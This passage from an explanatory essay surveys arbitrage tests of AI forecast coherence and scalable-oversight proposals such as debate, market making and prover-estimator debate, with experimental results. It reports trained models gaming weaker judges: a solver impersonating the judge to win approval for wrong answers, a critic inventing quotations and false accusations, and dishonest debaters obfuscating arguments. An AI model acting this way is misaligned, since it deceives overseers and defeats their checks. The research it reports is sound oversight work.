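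The same number measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. Raising each half by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 gives 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. The halves now add up to the whole, up to rounding, and no coherent forecast comes closer to all three stated numbers. In general, if a coherent forecast lies within a distance *d* of every stated probability, then each contract is mispriced by at most *d* according to that forecast. Bets that total one contract therefore cannot earn more than *d* on average, so they cannot guarantee more than *d*. The minimax theorem shows that the counterparty can always guarantee the smallest such *d*, which is therefore the largest guaranteed profit.

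This measure treats a gap of 0.1 the same wherever it occurs. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) consider that a defect and instead have the arbitrageur trade against a logarithmic market scoring rule. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60, the arbitrageur is guaranteed a profit of about 0.010. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total 0.1 away from 1, but they yield about 0.057, because the logarithmic rule puts more weight on errors near 0 and 1.

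Checking claims for full coherence becomes hard when there are many of them, since each new claim can double the number of atoms. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* notes that the problem is NP-complete for an arbitrary set of claims, which means no known method is fast in every case. The paper therefore limits the adversary to bets on a few claims at a time, such as a claim and its negation, or two premises and a conclusion. This keeps the computation small, but the test can miss contradictions that appear only across a longer list.

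### Contradictions in stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar applied their linear program to 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a stock paired with a trading day between August and December 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if each question came from a different user.

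They did most of their work with GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. An adversary betting against it could guarantee a mean profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six. Rounding explains little of this, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, lost an average of 0.199 per unit.

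Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, while the models' guaranteed losses differed by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, the arbitrage profit separated 101 with 95% confidence and the Brier score separated 32. One likely reason is that a Brier score depends partly on how the stocks happened to move, which adds noise that the arbitrage profit doesn't have. A test for contradictions can therefore rank models more finely with the same number of questions, although it ranks them by coherence rather than accuracy.

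Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. They found mean profits between 0.0070 and 0.0080.

### The choice of events

A single forecast cannot contradict itself, and in the example above, removing any one of the three forecasts leaves the other two consistent. Adding events to a set can only raise the arbitrage profit or leave it unchanged. A low profit may therefore mean that the examiner asked about too few related events, and two systems can be compared only if they answered the same questions.

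Questions that link several outcomes expose more contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added 16 events involving both, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. Part of the rise could come from asking more questions, so they also compared sets of eight events each. In the linked sets, four joint events made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the other sets, the joint events belonged to different single-stock events, so their probabilities had no such total to match. Profit was about 0.001 higher on the linked sets for two stocks, and about 0.002 higher in a similar test for two days.

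An examiner does not have to fix the list of events in advance. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new problems based on the contradictions found so far. This would make the test harder to prepare for, but different systems would then answer different questions.

### The way of asking

The wording of a query can matter more than the choice of events. Andrews and Sarkar inserted short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the seven notes increased the contradictions, in some cases by an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from a note that expressed optimism about the stock and one that gave the requester's gut feeling as a probability of about 70%. Such a note can cause contradictions by pulling every answer in the same direction. If it raises the forecasts for both an event and its negation, the two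 add up to more than 1. The requester's optimism might count as evidence about the stock, but it doesn't justify contradictory answers.

Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns fell in each range reduced the contradictions, but instructing it to do the counting itself increased them sharply. Revealing the company's name and a recent headline also increased them. Across five repetitions, 95% of the model's answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause of the contradictions.

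Contradictions shrank to about the size of rounding error when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one query. The model could evidently produce coherent forecasts when given the related questions together. Whether separate queries or a joint query is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. Separate queries show what users who each ask one question will encounter, and what an adversary could exploit by spreading its questions across sessions.

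Asking all the questions at once does not make every system more consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 passages about everyday inferences or medical research, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. Jev's two probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, which corresponds to a guaranteed profit of 0.032 per unit staked. The average error was still 0.064 when they sent all the questions about a passage together.

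Li and colleagues also compared two ways of getting probabilities from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. When they used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, the probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a total of 1 by 0.293, usually because they were too low. The model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write its probabilities down, the total was off by 0.122, and the answers were on average too high. An arbitrage test therefore evaluates a model together with the method used to get its probabilities. Li and colleagues did not control for rewording, so part of what they measured may be sensitivity to phrasing in general.

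### Coherent and wrong

The most obvious objection is that coherent forecasts can be badly wrong, like the daily forecasts of snow in Cairo. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% and who loses nothing to an arbitrageur. In Li and colleagues' test, a system could pass every check without reading the passage by giving each label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3.

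The defence rests on evidence that existing models that contradict themselves less also tend to forecast better. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91. Some of the models may have learned about the forecast period in training, which could have improved their Brier scores.

Paleka and colleagues studied the relationship across ten logical rules. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o turned these into sets of related questions, and a further check discarded sets that did not have the intended logical structure. Each forecaster answered the questions separately, and most of them worked through 5,000 sets. The researchers then correlated the arbitrage profit on each rule with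 the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate:

| Rule | Condition on the forecasts | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of its values given B and given not B, weighted by their probabilities | 0.20 | −0.11 |
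| All ten rules | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster who knows nothing can satisfy some of the rules more easily than others. Someone who says 50% to every question passes the negation and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check tracks accuracy so much better.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models are better at both tasks, which would produce a correlation even if neither ability helped the other. For comparison, they correlated Brier scores with error rates on college-level exam questions and got 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news articles. The combined arbitrage measure did only slightly better. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the forecasts differ from what random sampling would produce, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency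 is therefore a useful sign of accuracy among models that nobody has trained to be consistent. So that examiners can use it before the answers are known, they have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

If contradictions indicate error, removing them might improve accuracy, and a theorem supports this. Suppose a forecaster gives an event and its negation 0.60 each. The squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever happens. Changing both forecasts to 0.50, the nearest coherent pair, reduces the total to 0.50. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* extends an earlier proof that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. The reduction is at least the squared distance moved.

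However, the guaranteed improvement is usually small. In the stock example, each of the three forecasts moves by 0.011, so the total squared error falls by only about 0.0004. The guarantee also applies only to the total, so an individual forecast can get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right, but it reduces the squared error of the second by more.

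Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to test the idea. For each question, the system generates a related one, such as its negation, and gets probabilities for both from the underlying model. It then calculates the prices that an arbitrageur would trade towards and returns the price for the original question as its new forecast. The researchers ran it on GPT-4o-mini, and in some versions they applied this adjustment repeatedly.

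The repair reduced contradictions of the kind it targeted, but it did not reliably reduce other kinds or improve accuracy. It does not even guarantee consistency on the targeted rule. Suppose a model answers 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a rewording and 0.70 to a rewording of that rewording. Averaging each answer with the next gives about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first rewording, which still differ.

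More recent work has had better results, but mostly not because of the consistency requirement. Yuan and colleagues started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, on questions from a regularly updated benchmark called ForecastBench. For each question they generated related ones and trained a smaller model to revise all the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. Its training rewarded accuracy on past questions, penalised contradictions and discouraged large changes. They compared it with several alternatives on 1,587 test questions. A negative number in the table is an improvement over the original forecasts, and the last column covers sets of forecasts that should add up to 1:

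| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without the reasoning behind the forecasts | −2.7% | −82% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Dropping the penalty made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy. Neither did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question, which improved the Brier score by 8.9%. Removing the reasoning had a large effect. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from learning how to weigh the reasoning, while the penalty mainly removes contradictions. A forecaster can also become perfectly consistent but less accurate, as GPT-5.1 did in its own attempt.

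### Training against an arbitrageur

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* goes further by making the arbitrageur part of a model's training. Its first experiment measured how exploitable several small open models already were. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit staked, below the 0.05 threshold set in advance for abandoning the project. Profits were larger when the same claim was posed in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one earned an average of 0.15 per unit against a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 against one with 7 billion.

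The study offers a theoretical explanation for this kind of contradiction. Suppose a model learns from two authors who disagree about a claim. The one who believes it wrote 75% of the texts in one style and 25% of those in another. A model that predicts the texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.75 in the first style and 0.25 in the second. An arbitrageur can buy a contract on the claim at 0.25 and sell one at 0.75, for a guaranteed gain of 0.50. The model predicts the texts correctly, because style is evidence of who wrote them. But a user's choice of language or format is not evidence about the claim, and more data or a larger model would not remove the discrepancy.

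The training experiments penalised a 1.5-billion-parameter model for whatever the best arbitrageur could win from it, using bets on negations and on differences between formats. In the first experiment, the median profit from negation bets fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only to answer factual questions. However, in two of the four runs, the model became more consistent while its accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions fell to the level of guessing. Some models moved towards 0.50 for everything, and others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

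A second experiment added a Brier-score penalty on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit from negation bets averaged 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, against 83% for the comparison model. Eight of the ten runs met the study's standard for stability. A later experiment kept the Brier penalty but removed the arbitrageur. Profit from negation bets still fell by more than half, but differences between formats did not shrink, so the earlier reduction in those differences came from the arbitrageur.

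Another version replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network that had to find profitable bets. Half of the bets were decoys that rested on a false logical relation and could never guarantee a profit. Without being told which bets were decoys, the network learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine ones. This is some evidence that an adversary can discover contradictions without a list of rules, though all the claims came from templates rather than ordinary text.

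The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters. One of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Four more runs with different settings avoided the problem, but four runs are too few to show whether the method is reliable at that size.

Before any arbitrage training, the study's 7-billion-parameter model showed almost no contradictions within a format, but it was also nearly certain of almost every answer. A model that gives a claim a probability of 1 and its negation 0 is coherent whether or not the claim is true. Some of the larger models' apparent coherence was therefore overconfidence, which an arbitrageur who bets only on contradictions cannot detect.

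Paleka and colleagues warned that a model trained on consistency might score better on it without forecasting any better. They suggested having an adversary choose the checks it expects the model to fail. A learned arbitrageur does something close to this, but the collapsed runs show that training also needs known outcomes or facts to keep the answers accurate.

### From probabilities to choices

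Andrews extends the approach to AI systems that make choices without stating probabilities. De Finetti's theorem is one of the representation theorems, which show that behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the one for spending decisions.

Suppose an AI agent shops for apples and pears on two days with a budget of 9 each day. On the first day apples cost 1 and pears 2, and it buys one apple and four pears. On the second day apples cost 2 and pears 1, and it buys four apples and one pear. Each day it spends all 9, although the other day's basket would have cost only 6. Someone who could buy each basket on the day it cost 6, and sell it to the agent for 9 on the other day, would make 3 on each. Economists call this a money pump.

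Afriat's theorem covers any number of choices. An agent reveals a preference for one basket over another if it buys the first when it could have afforded the second. If it reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C, it also reveals one for A over C. The rule is that an agent must never buy a basket when one it has revealed to be at least as good would have cost strictly less. The theorem is that choices obey this rule if and only if some consistent set of preferences explains them all. Andrews proposes measuring violations by how much an examiner would have to shrink the budgets used to compare baskets for the contradictions to disappear. In the example, the budgets would have to shrink by a third, because each rejected basket cost two thirds of what the agent spent.

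Early results for language models were good. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 such problems in four areas, including food and financial risk, and found that shrinking the budgets by an average of less than 0.3% would have removed the contradictions. People in comparable experiments were less consistent. But each problem involved only two goods and the number of budgets was limited, so a wider range of choices could reveal more contradictions. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning a model a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.

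The theorem does not establish whether the preferences are good. An agent that consistently pursued a harmful goal would pass, just as a dogmatic forecaster passes the test for probabilities.

A third test examines beliefs and preferences together, since a model might have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences and still not act on the probabilities it states. The model repeatedly divides a budget, at different prices, among contracts that each pay out in a different state of the world. A 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one attitude to risk could explain all the choices. A linear program can check the condition, but Andrews found no study that applied this test to a language model.

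## The case for debate, where the counterparty argues and a judge settles

Suppose an AI system advises a town to replace its old bridge rather than repair it. The town will never see how the other choice would have turned out, so no outcome can settle a bet on the advice. Searching for contradictions may not help either, since bad advice can be consistent. Advocates of debate would have a second AI system attack the advice in front of a judge and earn a reward for changing the judge's mind. The second system can still gain from mistakes in the advice, but only from those it can get the judge to recognise.

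### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent can win only if the other loses.

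"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate over where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, not everything about the two places. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, an unanswered objection is evidence that no good answer exists.

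Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar facing a capable opponent will usually lose, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not in others.

It also holds for counting primes, another of the paper's examples. Suppose Alice misstates how many primes there are below a million. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice must divide that half again. After about 20 divisions they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks like this could settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes finding the best move in many board games.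 The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. Two programs that saw the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time after a debate. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time. Commitment works like a posted price because it stops the liar from adapting its claim to whatever the opponent reveals. However, neither program could falsify a pixel, whereas a debater arguing about a bridge could invent an inspection report.

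### Hubinger's market-making method

A debate ends in a win or a loss. Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *AI safety via market making* proposes a variant that produces a probability. It trains two models, a predictor and an adversary, and for a yes-or-no question it works as follows:

1. The predictor states the probability that a human judge will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary, which can put questions to the predictor, makes the statement that it expects to change this prediction the most, in either direction.
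3. The predictor reads the statement and predicts again.
4. The two models repeat steps 2 and 3 until no statement changes the prediction, or until they reach a set number of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the statements and gives a final probability, *p*\*.

The adversary's reward for each statement is the size of the change in the prediction. The predictor's penalty for each prediction *p* is

−*p*\* ln *p* − (1 − *p*\*) ln(1 − *p*)

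which is the logarithmic score with the judge's final belief in place of an outcome. After training on many questions, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker and the adversary to a trader who can influence the event. Suppose a contract costs 0.40 and the trader can take an action that raises the event's probability to 0.80. The trader doubles their money on average by buying first and then acting. If the price stays stable when traders have such powers, then probably nothing they could do would change the probability much. In the training method, the event is the judge's conclusion and the actions are arguments.

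For example, suppose the question is whether the town should replace its bridge, and the judge doesn't know three relevant facts. The main cables are corroded, the inspection method tends to overstate corrosion, and repairs would close the bridge for longer than replacement would. Early in training, the predictor can tell how the judge would react to the statements made so far, but it does not anticipate the next one. The judge ends at 0.65:

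| Latest statement | Prediction | Adversary's reward | Predictor's penalty above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | | 0.127 |
| The cables are corroded | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.061 |
| The inspection overstates corrosion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.046 |
| Repairs mean a longer closure | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |

With more training, the predictor learns to start at 0.65 and stay there when the adversary mentions the corrosion, because it expects the rebuttal. The adversary then earns nothing, whatever it argues.

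The adversary in the example earns 0.85 in total for moving the prediction by only 0.25 overall. An adversary that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces or moving the judge's prediction back and forth. Hubinger therefore requires both models to be myopic, meaning they consider only the reward for the current step, and proposes inspecting them during training to check that they are.

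### A price on the judge's change of mind

The adversary profits from any change in the judge's mind that the predictor fails to foresee. In the example, the first prediction was 0.25 below the judge's conclusion, whether or not the town should replace the bridge. If a false statement persuades the judge and no rebuttal undoes the effect, the predictor scores best by forecasting the judge's mistake. Hubinger concedes that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones, and suggests letting the adversary cross-examine earlier versions of itself so that it can earn a reward for exposing its own lies.

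Readers raised several other objections in the comments, including one about the length of the argument. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of 1,024 numbers. A debate needs about 10 steps, since the debaters can keep halving the list until they reach the disputed part. Under the market-making method, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the judge must do all 1,023 additions.

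Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves, so the judge would only have to check that they add up to the total. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, the argument leads it to the right answer for the longer one. The commenter doubted that this would work where nobody can say which questions are simpler. The predictor might then support its answers in a circle, justifying 8 − 5 = 2 by 2 + 5 = 8 and vice versa.

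The same commenter questioned whether training would converge. An adversary that earns nothing against a perfect predictor can do better by varying its arguments at random, because the predictor then cannot tell which ones the judge will hear. Hubinger answered that a truly myopic adversary would ignore how its habits affect the predictor, but the commenter expected ordinary training to produce the random strategy anyway.

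Another reader asked what the predictor would output for a question that takes people far longer to think through than any in its training. The reader's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger could not say, because the answer depends on how the model generalises. A prediction may therefore stop changing only because the judge has run out of time or ideas.

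### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always find the half that contains the error. Beth Barnes studied debates between people in 2020 and found that a dishonest debater could break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent could not find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is impractical. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that Alice is wrong somewhere, but he has to guess where. If he challenges a range that contains no factor, Alice can defend her claim until the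 argument reaches something the judge can check, and she wins.

An earlier solution required the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a human could check. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain how and why every part of the code works. That gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge only has to examine one small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

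Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make probabilities the centre of the game. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, does not have to find the false one. He gives probabilities for the subclaims, and Alice chooses which one to examine next and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. Her reward in each round is proportional to

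*a*(*z* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability for the claim under examination and *z* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if not. The number *a* is 1 if Alice says the probability is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. This is the profit from buying or selling one contract at Bob's price, so Alice is a counterparty betting against his forecasts.

In every round but the last, the protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random, using Bob's own probabilities, and settles the bet by whether the claim would follow from those answers. On average, Alice can profit only if Bob's probability for the claim disagrees with his probabilities for its parts. These rounds therefore test for contradictions, much like an arbitrage check, without finding out whether the claim is true. In the last round, the question is small enough for a human to answer, and that answer settles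 the bet.

Suppose Alice's number has exactly one factor in the region she searches, and she divides that region into ten ranges. Bob gives her claim that the number is prime a probability of 0. He gives each range a 0.90 chance of containing no factor, because he believes exactly one of the ten contains one. These forecasts are consistent. If Alice bets that 0.90 is too low for some range, and the debate continues until a human can settle the bet, she gains 0.10 nine times in ten and loses 0.90 the other time, so her average gain is zero. To make money, she would have to know where the factor is. Bob can therefore resist the argument without finding its flaw.

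Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, averaged over many questions, Bob can always find probabilities that give Alice almost no opportunity to profit. He needs more computing power than she does, by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are but grows very quickly with their number. This factor includes 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. That is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

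The protocol makes an honest Alice's task harder, because Bob can undermine a sound argument by expressing a little doubt about every step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability *ρ* if doubts of up to *ε* about each subclaim never create more than *ρε* doubt about the conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 100.

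If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every question about it, her expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, which may be a weak training signal. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. The theorem also assumes that the human's answers to the smallest questions are correct, so it offers no protection against a judge who gets those wrong.

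### Settling by a later forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs neither a judge nor an outcome. Traders give their forecasts one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and after every forecast the market closes with some fixed probability. The market then scores all but the last few traders on how well they matched the final forecast, again using the logarithmic score, with the final forecast in place of the outcome.

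The design works because people cannot expect better information to change their minds in a particular direction. Suppose a trader believes the probability is 0.70 and thinks a better-informed trader will later say either 0.90 or 0.50, with equal chances, which average to 0.70. The final forecast sets the weights when averaging the scores for the event happening and not happening. The trader's expected score is therefore the same as if the event itself settled the bet and had a 70% chance of happening, so reporting 0.70 is best.

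Traders have some incentive to mislead because their reports can influence the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that the possible gain from misleading is small if later traders bring enough information of their own. Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium. If every trader expects the others to say 0.99, then 0.99 is each trader's best answer too. Like Hubinger's method, the market penalises traders for failing to predict where opinion will end up, so it doesn't penalise a mistake they all share.

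### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), after earlier experiments with one- and two-turn debates had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Judges in the 2023 study answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

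*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden text, with language models as the debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one, while weaker AI judges scored 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) let judges see everything the debaters saw, and debate no longer consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from judges weighing arguments better.

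In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out another problem with the comparison: many studies make consultancy look worse than it is by forcing the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. In their experiment, one model wrote its own solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

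Adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings. It made no detectable difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims rather than just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with betting theory, in which a counterparty needs to know something that the price does not reflect. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from one good critique rather than the long exchange on which the theory of debate relies.

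Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. They asked each person for an answer at the start and again at the end, and balanced the groups so that about half of each group began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. With only about 100 people in each of the five conditions, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, so the evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs is stronger than the evidence that it leads people to the truth.

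Irving and colleagues worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested taking a majority vote. Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, weighting each by the person's confidence, and found that accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve their answers further.

Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either true or false beliefs and put them in panels of seven. During discussion, copies in a minority with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while copies in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The false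 beliefs came from instructions, which may have made the copies hold them more firmly. Even so, the results are evidence that the truth is not always easier to defend.

### Training models to win

Nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to beat the judge they faced. Training them to do so is a harder test, because it gives a model thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The trained model both solved problems and criticised the solutions. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgements in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

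Without a critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The critic therefore made it harder for the model to win approval through persuasion alone, though it raised peak accuracy only slightly.

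The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long arguments, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. Telling it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, since it earned more by attacking them. When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply largely restored its accuracy, but it too resorted to capital letters and accusations. The solver's mathematics improved even as the arguments became less honest, so a debate can be useful for training even if its transcript is not a reliable guide to the truth.

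### Debaters who bet on themselves

A debater can also forecast the verdict, as Hubinger's predictor does. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten language models on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and after each of its speeches a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on itself to win.

The models' average bet on their own victory was 72.9 out of 100 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of debates, both models ended at 75 or higher. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is too strong for any single debate, because each model placed its final bet before reading its opponent's last speech. But one side wins each debate, so calibrated bets must average 50 over many debates. A counterparty who sold each model a contract paying 1 if that model won, priced at its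 final bet, would have collected an average of 1.67 per debate and paid out 1, without needing to know which side won.

This was fortunate for the study, because its AI judges were unreliable. They disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Models were still overconfident when they debated copies of themselves, and their average bets rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the bets began at 50 but still rose to 57.1. Asking the models to consider how the opponent might win reduced the increase to about 3 points. The experiment tests only whether a model can tell how well its own argument is going, and a persuasive debater could be very bad at that.

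Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a version of the market-making method on 16 language models. One copy of a model gave a probability with its reasons, a second copy argued for whatever would change the probability most, and the first copy then answered again. This repeated for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the final answers with the first ones on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

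On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 13 of the 16 models became more accurate. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 17. On questions about justice, only nine improved, and seven of those were Qwen models. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

The experiment leaves out most of what makes Hubinger's proposal distinctive. It has no separate judge whose final belief the model must predict, and it doesn't train either model. Some of the gain may come from giving a model several chances to reconsider, since the comparison is with its first answer. The stopping rule would also accept 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60 as a settled opinion, although the answer changes from no to yes. The results show that many models can make good use of objections from a copy of themselves. Testing whether a predictor learns to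 foresee a judge's change of mind would require a judge who does not share the model's blind spots.

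## The case for question sets scored by rule

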